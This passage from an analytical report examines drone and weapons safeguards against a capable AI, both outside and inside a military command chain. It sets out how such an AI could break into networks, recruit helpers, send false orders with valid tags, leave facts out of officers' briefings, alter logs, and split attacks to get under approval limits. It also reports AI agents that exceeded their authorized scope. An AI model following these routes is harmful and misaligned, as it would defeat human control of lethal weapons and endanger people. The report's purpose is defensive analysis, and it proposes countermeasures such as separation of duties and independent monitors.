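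Ukrainian practice now reaches the American arsenal directly. Six of the eight companies at a Pentagon competition for bomber drones on 13 November were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. An American competitor, Swarm Defense, built its prototype in two and a half weeks, less than half the time the HACMS attack team spent on one vehicle.

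The accounts of these purchases provide evidence about China's role as a supplier of cheap parts, but little about how its forces authenticate orders or limit their own drones. They are not enough to support a claim that China has dropped a particular safeguard. Such a claim can still influence American decisions, because each side in a race responds to what it believes about the other.

### Whether a race removes restraints

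Suppose that requiring a person to approve each attack reduces a force's hits by 10 percent. If two rivals both keep the rule, neither gains an advantage. If only one drops it, that side hits more targets than the other, so each has a reason to drop it whatever the other does. A jam-resistant link increases hits, so each side wants it anyway. By this reasoning, militaries in an arms race keep safeguards that also help against the enemy, such as authenticated links, and drop those that only restrain their own weapons, such as human approval and short endurance.

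| Safeguard | How it helps its owner | Recent American record |
|---|---|---|
| Jam-resistant link | More drones reach the target | Competitions reward it |
| Authenticated orders | Stops forged orders, if an enemy tries to send them | No published score for it |
| Fuze safety | Protects the drone's own crew | Still mandatory |
| Access limits and logs in the command network | Hinder and expose intruders | Missing from the 2025 prototype; the Army says it has since dealt with the risks |
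| Short range | Limits what an intruder can do with a seized drone | Strike distance doubled from 10 to 20 kilometres between the first two Gauntlets |
| Human approval during flight | Stops an intruder who lacks the approval | Still possible, but autonomy earns an advantage |

The trend in range and autonomy supports the argument. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, the organizers planned to jam the drones continuously and to reward, but not require, features such as automatic target recognition. The drones still had operators, but constant jamming pushes designers either to obtain approval before the link fails or to do without approval.

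The evidence on links is more mixed. A fiber-optic drone from the company Skycutter won the first Gauntlet with 99.3 points out of 100, against 87.5 for the runner-up, and Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the lead to the drone's immunity to jamming. That explanation is doubtful, because continuous jamming began only with the second Gauntlet, where Skycutter came fourth among long-range drones. The competition also rewards links for staying open without testing whether they reject forged orders, so an unauthenticated radio that resisted jamming could score as well as an authenticated one.

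The safeguards that survive seem to be those whose absence shows up quickly, in an accident or a failed test. The Pentagon has kept safe-and-arm devices, which restrain its own weapons and do nothing to the enemy, because the first people a faulty warhead kills are usually the soldiers carrying it. The Army's prototype network lacked access limits and logs, which would have helped against an enemy, but nobody at a firing demonstration notices a missing log. Neither case fits the argument that militaries keep safeguards that help against an enemy and drop those that only restrain their own weapons.

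The argument is also wrong to treat human consent and short endurance only as restraints, because both also protect against the enemy by limiting what an intruder can do with a weapon. How much they help depends on how likely a takeover is, and there is no confirmed public case of an enemy remotely turning an armed military drone on its owner. Commanders who think this will never happen see only drawbacks in these safeguards. A single well-documented case could quickly change their view.

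### Whether commanders would refuse an insecure weapon

Commanders have their own reasons to keep safeguards even if rivals drop them. A weapon that might turn on them is worse than no weapon, and soldiers can leave equipment they distrust unused. The Pentagon has given soldiers' opinions some weight. Autonomy Global reports that the organizers built the first Gauntlet around the question "Would You Take This Drone to Battle?", and scores in the second Gauntlet combined mission results with operators' ratings. Some soldiers who tested the Army's network kept maps on whiteboards as a backup, although Axios says this was because they were still learning to use the new tablets.

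Soldiers can judge reliability much better than security, however. Someone who flies a drone for four days will notice a weak battery or a blurred camera, but has no way to notice that the drone would also accept a stranger's commands. Travis Metz of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the program, told Brest that the military needs hundreds of thousands of drones just for training. Those flights will expose unreliable models, but will reveal security flaws only if someone attacks the drones. Soldiers may even prefer a less secure drone if it has no passwords or approvals to slow them down.

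Commanders' distrust can therefore protect safeguards only if they learn about a weapon's weakness before they need the weapon. An attack test during the competitions would show them the weakness and could help settle the argument about races. The organizers could have a team try to forge orders to each drone, replace its software and extract its keys, then show the results to half of the soldiers who rate the drones. If those soldiers rated insecure drones much lower than the other half did, that would support the belief that commanders reject weapons they cannot trust. If the ratings hardly differed, the organizers would have to make security a requirement, because soldiers' preferences would not ensure it.

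The remaining Gauntlets will provide a second test of these explanations as prices fall towards $3,000. If the race argument is right, the Pentagon will relax its rules on ending missions and making warheads inert before it accepts drones that fail under jamming. Cuts to authentication or software checks would instead suggest that safeguards are dropped for cost and convenience, even where the enemy could exploit their absence. A public record of each waiver, with its date, its reason and the official who granted it, would help outsiders tell which explanation is right. Records from Ukraine and Russia would be more informative, especially if they showed whether units that lost a drone to a takeover then paid for better protection.

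## How the safeguards fare against a capable AI outside the command chain

Suppose an AI system outside the command chain tries to take over an army's drones. Nobody has given it a key, a login or authority over any weapon. It is good at breaking into computers and persuading people, it can run thousands of copies of itself, and it has money to pay people for physical work. The safeguards would face the same attempts whether an enemy state or a criminal group directed the system or it acted on its own.

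A capable AI outside the command chain starts with none of the access that defines the four classes of adversary. It has to reach the command link, the software supply chain or the hardware, or obtain someone's valid authority.

### What tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated computer networks it builds, called ranges, without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It failed on "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems and so is the closest of these tests to a weapon's machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten tries.

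Two OpenAI models have since solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger protections than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a way in. The models started with a network connection but no login. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

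The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and some Windows protections were off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. But AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and more money or a human guide could have improved them.

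Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

OpenAI has reached a similar judgment about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and at the model's launch it confirmed that Astra had. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In a test by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and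 its predecessor solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people whose researchers include AISI staff. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a chat. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by about eight. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by seven.

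None of these tests involved a drone, a fuze or a military command link. The results apply most directly to the companies that make drones and the headquarters that plan missions, since they run ordinary office networks. Drones have far fewer programs to attack, and many never connect to the internet.

### Codes, keys and the people who hold them

Sound cryptography should hold against this adversary. The radio link limits how fast anyone can guess an authentication tag, and running more copies of an AI does not speed up the link. A random 32-byte key is too long for anyone to find by brute force.

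An AI might instead find a weakness in the mathematics. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and it is unclear which systems they meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two American standards designed to resist such computers, including the one for digital signatures. The Cornell cryptographer Noah Stephens-Davidowitz said the attack would need far more computing power than is realistic, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

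Tags made with a shared secret key do not depend on this mathematics. Digital signatures are more exposed, and those that protect firmware are the hardest to replace. The NSA, whose guidance covers weapons, warns that they may be "difficult or impossible to update" once a buyer has the equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The spare public keys that a factory stores in a drone do not help if they all use the same algorithm, because breaking it defeats them all. A safer design requires two signatures based on different mathematics, in line with the advice of Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT to combine several systems.

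An AI is more likely to get in through errors in the software around the cryptography, and the cyber tests measure skill at finding such errors. An AI that used one to take over a ground station could send valid orders, but it could not arm a warhead that also needs a signature from a separate device.

The manufacturer may be a better target for the AI than any ground station, because a change slipped into its build system could carry a valid signature and reach every drone. If the software also had to be built separately and signed by the armed forces, the AI would have to break into two organizations.

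An attacker could also get in through staff. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports NCSC figures that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began by one of four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The figures cover organizations in Britain, not armed forces, but soldiers also use passwords and email.

It is unclear how far the persuasion results carry over to soldiers. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about public policy, and moving someone's opinion by 14 points is much easier than getting an officer to approve an attack. Many of the effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from about 13 points to two. The fading offers little protection here, because a deception only has to last until the officer approves the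 attack.

The AI's advantage in the study seems to have come from the amount of information it produced, since it did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. An army can remove much of the AI's advantage by accepting authorization requests only in a short, fixed form over an authenticated channel, and by requiring officers to confirm anything unusual with a person they already know.

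### Fuzes, sealed modules and hired hands

Software, however capable, cannot reach a fuze that senses the launch with its own instruments, or a sealed module on a drone in a guarded depot. To get past either, an AI needs people, who might work for pay or might not know who they are working for. They could supply a crashed drone from the battlefield or a maintenance laptop, or take a job in a warehouse.

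The donation experiment is weak evidence that an AI could recruit such people, because giving a few pence to charity is legal, unlike stealing from a depot. Human recruiters can also offer bribes, but an AI could approach far more people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would agree to help. A recruiter who approaches 50 people has about a 5 percent chance of finding one, while an AI that approaches 5,000 can expect to find five. However, if one in ten of the people the AI approaches reports it, the army also receives 500 warnings, so an easy way to report suspicious offers is a cheap and useful safeguard.

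How much a helper can achieve depends on the weapon's design. Giving each drone its own key limits what the helper can learn from a stolen drone. A fuze that ignores the flight computer would keep malicious software from detonating warheads in a depot, even if the helper brought the software in on a portable drive.

AI may also make evaluators' grades for tamper-resistant hardware too high. In the earlier Common Criteria example, extracting a key from a captured drone scored 14 points, six of them for expertise, and so required "moderate" attack potential. If an AI's advice let a competent technician do the same work, expertise would score three points and the total would fall to 11, one grade lower. No test described here has measured whether AI helps that much with laboratory work, which takes manual skill as well as knowledge. Evaluators should at least recalculate old grades assuming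 that expertise is no longer scarce.

### Geofences

An AI could attack a geofence through the drone's position signal or its firmware. Sending a false position requires a transmitter within range of the drone, so the AI would need a helper with equipment near the front. The AI might be better than the Texas team at predicting how a spoofed autopilot will react, but it would still need a radar or camera to track the drone.

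An AI needs no transmitter to attack the firmware or the boundary data, and breaking into the ground station may be enough. The best protection is an independent cut-off that accepts only boundaries signed on a separate device.

### How layers of protection add up

Suppose an unauthorized order has to get past three barriers, the check on the order, the geofence and the arming chip, and each fails 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

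0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 attempts.

Now add a 2 percent chance that a single flaw defeats all three, perhaps an error in a cryptographic library that they share:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 = 0.0201, or about 2 percent.

The total risk is now about 160 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared flaw, so halving the chance of that flaw would nearly halve the total.

With a one in 8,000 chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 8,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost as much as a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy, all 8,000 would cost $1.3 million, enough to buy about 270 drones at the average price the Pentagon has paid so far.

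An attacker needs far fewer attempts if each barrier stays down once it has fallen, because the attacker can then work on one barrier at a time. That takes an average of 20 attempts per barrier, or 60 in all. Designers can prevent this by making the attacker start again, for example with keys that expire after every flight and a restart that clears any intruder's software. An alarm after repeated failures also helps if someone responds to it, and Zero Energy had nobody to do so.

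If each drone in a fleet of 10,000 identical drones is attacked once, the army would lose about one to independent failures. The shared flaw adds a 2 percent chance of losing all 10,000. The average loss is about 200, but any single attack on the fleet is likely to take either almost none of the drones or all of them. An army can change these odds by buying several designs. The table assumes each design has its own 2 percent chance of a shared flaw and leaves out the rare independent failures.

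| Designs in a fleet of 10,000 | Chance of losing every drone | Chance of losing at least one design | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 200 |
| Two | 0.04% | 4% | 200 |
| Four | 0.000016% | 8% | 200 |

Buying more designs makes small disasters more common and a total one almost impossible, though it does not reduce the average loss. This tradeoff is usually good for an army that has to keep fighting the next day, but it requires more testing, spare parts and training. The designs also have to be truly different, and even drones from rival companies may share an autopilot, radio chip or software library.

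The 2 percent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for any weapon. The real figure depends partly on the attacker. If a design has a 10 percent chance of containing a shared flaw, and human attackers would find such a flaw one time in five, their chance of taking over the fleet is 2 percent. An AI that found such flaws four times in five would have an 8 percent chance against the same weapon.

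### Defenders with the same tools

The owner can run the same search first. If the owner's AI also finds such flaws four times in five, and engineers repair what it finds, the chance that a flaw remains falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. An attacker's AI would then succeed at most 1.6 percent of the time, and less often if both sides use similar models that miss the same flaws. Similar methods are a drawback when an owner hires two teams to test a drone, but they help here because the owner has already repaired the flaws the attacker's AI is likely to find.

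Owners have other advantages, since they have the source code and can search before the drone reaches the front. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, or $2.80 for each of 60,000 drones. The runs can happen at the same time, which would ease the shortage of attack teams in the Pentagon's drone competitions.

Owners may also get the best models first. Haigh, citing AISI, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, lag the leading ones by four to six months. He expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Until then, a defender with access to the leading models has a better tool for finding vulnerabilities than an attacker who relies on downloads. Defenders have no such head start against a state that has equally good models or has stolen the leading ones.

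The published tests are better evidence that AI models can attack systems than that they can defend them. Solving a cyber range shows that a model can break in, but not that it can fix the vulnerability without breaking something else. A faulty repair to target-recognition software could be worse than the original flaw. For the most critical parts, rebuilding on a kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, as the HACMS researchers did, may be safer than repairing old code one error at a time.

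### Repairing weapons already in the field

The NCSC advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Armies would struggle to update drones that quickly. At five minutes per drone, ten technicians would need 83 hours to update 10,000 drones, even if all the drones were in one depot. Many will be in crates near the front or with units that have lost contact.

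The Department of War's September instruction also requires people to approve AI-written repairs to critical code. If an AI proposed 200 repairs and each took two hours to review, one reviewer would need ten weeks. Adding reviewers shortens the wait, but they need to understand the weapon. If reviewers rush, an intruder who has tampered with the AI's suggestions could get a harmful change through.

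An update can also help an enemy who has both the old and new software, because comparing them shows what the engineers changed and therefore where the flaw was. Drones that have not yet received the update are then in more danger, and AI is likely to shorten the time between the release and the first attack. Encrypting updates delays such attacks. It also helps to update the drones nearest the enemy first, because they are the most likely targets.

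Some flaws cannot be repaired because they are in a chip's permanent startup program or its circuits. The NSA generally advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. For a drone, isolation could mean switching off its radio and controlling it through an optical fiber, or accepting updates only by cable. If neither is enough, the army has to ground the drones. An attacker may be satisfied with that, and could even cause it by convincingly claiming to have found a flaw that does not exist. If the army also keeps drones of a second design, commanders can ground the first without leaving their troops undefended.

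Cheap drones are easier to protect in one respect, because an army that uses up its stock every month can include the fix in the next delivery. Missiles and large drones may stay in storage for decades, so their owners have to bring updates to them. An army can test how quickly it could fix a flaw by sending out a harmless update and timing how long it takes to reach 95 percent of the fleet. If that takes six months, open-weight models may have caught up with the AI that found the flaw before the last drones get the fix.

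## What changes when the AI is inside the command chain

An AI outside the command chain has to steal a key, break into a manufacturer's network or deceive an officer before it can use a weapon. An AI inside the chain is already past those barriers because the armed forces gave it a job there. It may plan missions, nominate targets, write code for ground stations or route orders to drones. It belongs in the same class of adversary, among the four, as people who hold valid authority, such as a corrupt officer.

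An AI in the command chain can misuse its position without any plan to seize weapons. An enemy may have tampered with its training or hidden instructions in a report it reads. It may also use means its users never approved to pursue a goal they set. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes how, in 2026, AI agents from leading laboratories exceeded their authorized scope and broke into outside computer systems.

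### Signed orders, selective briefings and altered records

A drone accepts an order that carries a valid tag or signature. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a radar site, and routing software then attaches the tag and transmits the order. If an AI runs that software, it can send the drone to a barracks instead, and the altered order will still have a valid tag, a new counter value, and the right station as its source. Changing the keys does not help, because the AI receives each new key as part of its work. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, a chain of command consists of individuals, so the AI has no authority to order the attack, but the drone cannot check whether an order came from someone with that authority.

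An AI without access to keys can still influence which orders people give. An officer typically sees a map, a labelled target and a ranked list of ways to attack it. The AI could leave out a report of civilians nearby, put its preferred option at the top, or present a guess as a confirmed sighting. The officer's signature would still be genuine. A signing device with its own screen would not help, because it shows the terms of the approval but not whether the building is a school. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

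An AI that maintains software or data can tamper with it months before an attack. It could add a hidden function to the ground station's code, which the armed forces would then sign along with the rest of the update. It could also delete a hospital from the list of places that commanders are forbidden to strike. If it can edit the logs too, investigators may be unable to tell its interference from a malfunction or an honest mistake. An AI that can also nominate targets could falsify a record, nominate the target that the record supports, and then erase the evidence.

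### How much of the work AI already does

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, combines several of these jobs. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images. The user selects one, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and the user orders the strike in the same program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group. Palantir, which builds the software, has added language models that answer analysts' questions and help them develop courses of action. During the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

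Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that Maven has more than 50,000 users and had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Part of the gain comes from removing people. Stanley said in March that the same work used to run through eight or nine systems, with humans moving detections from one to the next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of the other 1,980 probably had no power to stop a strike, but any of them might have noticed a problem.

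On 25 June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents present commanders with options "within seconds" and that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting", with humans in supervisory roles. As described, the agents cannot issue orders, but they can shape what a commander sees. The Department has not said publicly whether a technical barrier or only a policy keeps them from doing more.

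Other parts of the Pentagon are also building agents. An intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Army Cyber Command has agents that help run, defend and attack networks, and an agent that defends a network is well placed to hide activity on it. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human still checks all the agents' work, but that the command gives them more independence as they prove themselves.

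### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon has not published it, but Bloomberg reviewed the text for a story carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions a future in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The speed of war, it says, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces do. It requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

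These passages appear in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are probably a forecast rather than an instruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), a manual for writers of joint doctrine, introduced a "futures chapter" the previous November, which may be why this one exists. The Air Force updated its own targeting publication on 1 May to match the joint one. The summary in its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm but does not mention AI.

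Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by CSET, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements describe practice and do not bind anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) predicts that the updated Directive will retain human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems, but the 2023 edition contains no such requirement and calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

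The official's statement also leaves open which decisions count as critical. Launching a missile surely does, but removing an address from a list of protected sites might not. A human can also be in the loop for every strike while an AI determines everything the human knows about the target.

### Software that directs many drones

AI direction of drone swarms is less advanced. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission needs three to six people for a single small attack drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande. They argue that only software that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of drones at once can remove that limit. Ukraine's Delta system already keeps drones out of one another's way and analyses their video with AI, but a commander still typically decides whether to attack. Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, and Bondar and Mande doubt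 that it can easily grow into a system for directing thousands of drones in real time.

They also argue that software which selects targets and sends drones to attack them fits the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only at a headquarters. They want the update to say so in order to speed up American adoption, but the change would also matter for security. Reviewers now tend to look for the autonomous weapon in the drone. If a headquarters AI chooses the targets and each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives, every drone could be classified as semi-autonomous and skip senior review, and nobody would examine the AI. A reviewer who treats the AI as part of the weapon would have to ask who can alter it and what happens if its output is false.

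### The October 2026 review of ten AI projects

On 14 October GAO, the congressional audit office, published a review of the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. It surveyed officials on ten projects, some of which automatically identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
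- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after fielding.

Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The ten projects were selected from more than 300, so the results do not show how common these gaps are. GAO was not looking for an AI that misuses its access, but the teams' answers on monitoring are directly relevant to that danger, because an AI can pass every test before fielding and behave differently after an update or when it processes new kinds of data.

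The Pentagon has few people to correct these problems. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, although officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganization.

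### Which safeguards depend on the AI's honesty

A safeguard depends on an AI's honesty if it works only when the AI reports truthfully and stays within its task. The table covers an AI that runs in the headquarters or ground station, not inside the weapon.

| Safeguard | What a dishonest AI could do | Dependence on its honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication and keys | Send false orders with valid tags | Complete, if it can have orders tagged |
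| Signed firmware and secure startup | Hide a flaw in the code before people sign it | High, unless reviewers find the flaw |
| Verified kernel and separated components | Send false data through permitted channels | Low for the separation, high for the data |
| Fuze that senses the launch | Order a launch, after which the fuze arms as usual | Low in the depot, complete after launch |
| Arming chip that checks officers' signatures | Mislead the officers | High, if they see only what it shows them |
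| Independent geofence | Draw the boundary too wide | High, if nobody checks the boundary before signing it |
| Anti-tamper measures | Avoid them, since it has no need to open the weapon | They do not address this danger |
| Records of target selection | Alter or omit entries | Complete, if it can write to them |
| Short endurance | Launch from as close as possible | Very low |
| Physical custody of munitions | Request them on a false pretext | Low |
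| Human approval based on independent sources | Mislead some of the sources | Low, if it controls none of the others |

Short endurance still works as a safeguard when an AI is in the command chain, because no order can make a drone fly farther than its battery or fuel allows. The limit has to come from the weapon's full capacity, such as a battery that lasts only 50 kilometres. If a force instead relies on planning software to calculate a smaller fuel load for each mission, an AI that runs the software can request a full tank.

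Physical custody means that people keep warheads locked away and fit them by hand. If an army has 10,000 drones but has fitted warheads to only 500, an AI that took control of the whole fleet could attack with only those 500. The people who issue the warheads should confirm each large request with the unit's commander, in person or over a channel that the AI doesn't run. This safeguard disappears if an army stores drones fully armed in containers that open and launch them on a remote command. Such containers respond quickly and need few soldiers, but a designer who chooses them needs stronger controls elsewhere.

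A human's approval protects against an AI only if the human knows something the AI did not supply. Before signing, an officer might watch video directly from a drone, check the building on a current public map, or call a unit that can see it. A source is independent only if the AI did not choose, summarize or transmit it, so three reports summarized by the same AI count as one source.

Sources can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorized the snipers and machine gunners to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Nobody had deceived him. He thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine decide to fire in close combat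 on the ground.

### Checking a sample of targets

Officers cannot examine every target independently at Maven's pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although planners may have prepared many of the targets in Iran beforehand. If an independent check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 checks take 333 hours, which would require 28 officers each working a 12-hour shift. Having a second officer repeat each check would double the number of officers needed.

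Checking a random 5 percent takes only about 17 hours. It works well against an AI that lies often and badly against one that lies once:

| False targets among 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Officers can improve these odds by checking every target that would be disastrous to get wrong, such as any building in a town, and checking a sample of the rest. The AI must not know in advance which targets they will check, and it must not decide which targets are low-risk.

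### Separating duties

Banks do not let the employee who requests a payment also approve it and keep the accounts. An army can likewise give each AI at most one of these permissions: nominating targets, transmitting orders, changing software and writing to the logs. People approve the orders, using a key kept in a device that no AI can operate. An AI that nominates targets could still mislead an officer, but it could not replace the order the officer signed or delete the record of its own advice.

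Maven has developed in the opposite direction, since its main attraction is that users can do everything in one place. But users can keep a single screen while separate systems behind it, each with its own keys, handle the different jobs. The added delay would usually be a fraction of a second, apart from the time the officer takes to decide.

The separation also has to apply to individual agents. If agents inherit the permissions of the soldiers who build them, an officer's assistant might be able to do whatever the officer can. Each agent needs its own login, a short list of permitted actions and an expiry date, so that the logs show which agent acted and an administrator can cut it off without disabling the others.

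The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense* urges the Pentagon to demand software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. These explanations help with honest errors, but a deceptive AI can write false ones. It is safer to have a separate system record the AI's inputs and recommendations. Investigators can then rerun the AI on the same inputs and see whether it recommends the same target.

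### Monitors from different developers

An army can have a second AI check the first one's recommendations. If both come from the same developer, a flaw in their shared training may make the second miss the first one's errors or accept its deceptions. Using models from different developers reduces this risk. That was hardly possible on the Pentagon's classified networks while Anthropic was the only company supplying leading language models there. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide theirs, according to CSIS. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

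The monitor should receive the original sensor data through its own connection, and only a short, fixed-format recommendation from the first AI. If it reads the first AI's full argument, the argument may persuade it too, or contain instructions that it mistakes for its own. The monitor could, for example, compare every target with current public maps. Targeting experts have suggested this check as a way to flag anomalies for human review, according to NDTV.

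False alarms are the main practical problem with monitoring the AI for deception. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of deceptions and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest recommendations. If one recommendation in 10,000 is deceptive, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms for each deception, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Officers would soon learn to dismiss them. The monitor becomes more useful if it also catches ordinary errors, such as outdated addresses. These are likely to be much more common than deceptions, so officers would see more correct alarms.

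### Several people for large releases

Requiring more signatures for large attacks concentrates limited attention where a mistake would do the most harm. For instance, two of three officers might approve the release of up to 20 drones, while a larger release would need a fourth signature from a higher headquarters.

An AI that plans missions could evade this rule by splitting a 300-drone attack into fifteen groups of 20, each within the limit. A drone's arming chip cannot detect this because it has data only on its own authorization, but the officers' signing devices can. Each device could count the drones it has approved in the past day and block approvals past a limit until someone at the higher headquarters signs. The people who issue warheads can enforce the same limit by counting crates, which needs no software.

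At least one signing officer should have a different source of information and no contact with the AI that proposed the attack, so that one false report cannot mislead every signer.

### AI that follows the law

In its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, the research organization Forethought proposed that developers build military AI to follow the law, so that it would refuse to help a small group seize power illegally. Coups have usually required many soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse. If AI systems do the soldiers' work, that restraint disappears unless the systems can refuse as well.

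This proposal mainly addresses a commander who misuses an obedient AI. It adds much less protection against an AI that is itself the problem, because the owner also has to trust that AI to follow the law. Testers can give it unlawful orders to see whether it refuses, but an AI that recognized the test could behave well until it was deployed.

Whether an order is lawful also depends on facts, such as whether the target is a barracks or a school. If an enemy or a corrupt officer feeds the AI false records, it may obey an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one, and an enemy who learned how to trigger refusals could use them to disarm a force. Designers can limit that danger by having the AI refuse to take part and notify a second commander and a legal adviser, without blocking people from carrying out the order by other means. The AI's refusal would then have much the same effect as a soldier's.

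Someone also has to decide which interpretation of the law the AI applies. The Pentagon and Anthropic are already in a dispute over the related question of what a supplier may forbid its customer to do. Anthropic refused contract language that would have allowed "any lawful use" of its model Claude and removed limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, CSIS reports. A law-following AI would fit more easily with the June memorandum if the government itself specified and tested the AI's refusals.

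### Speed

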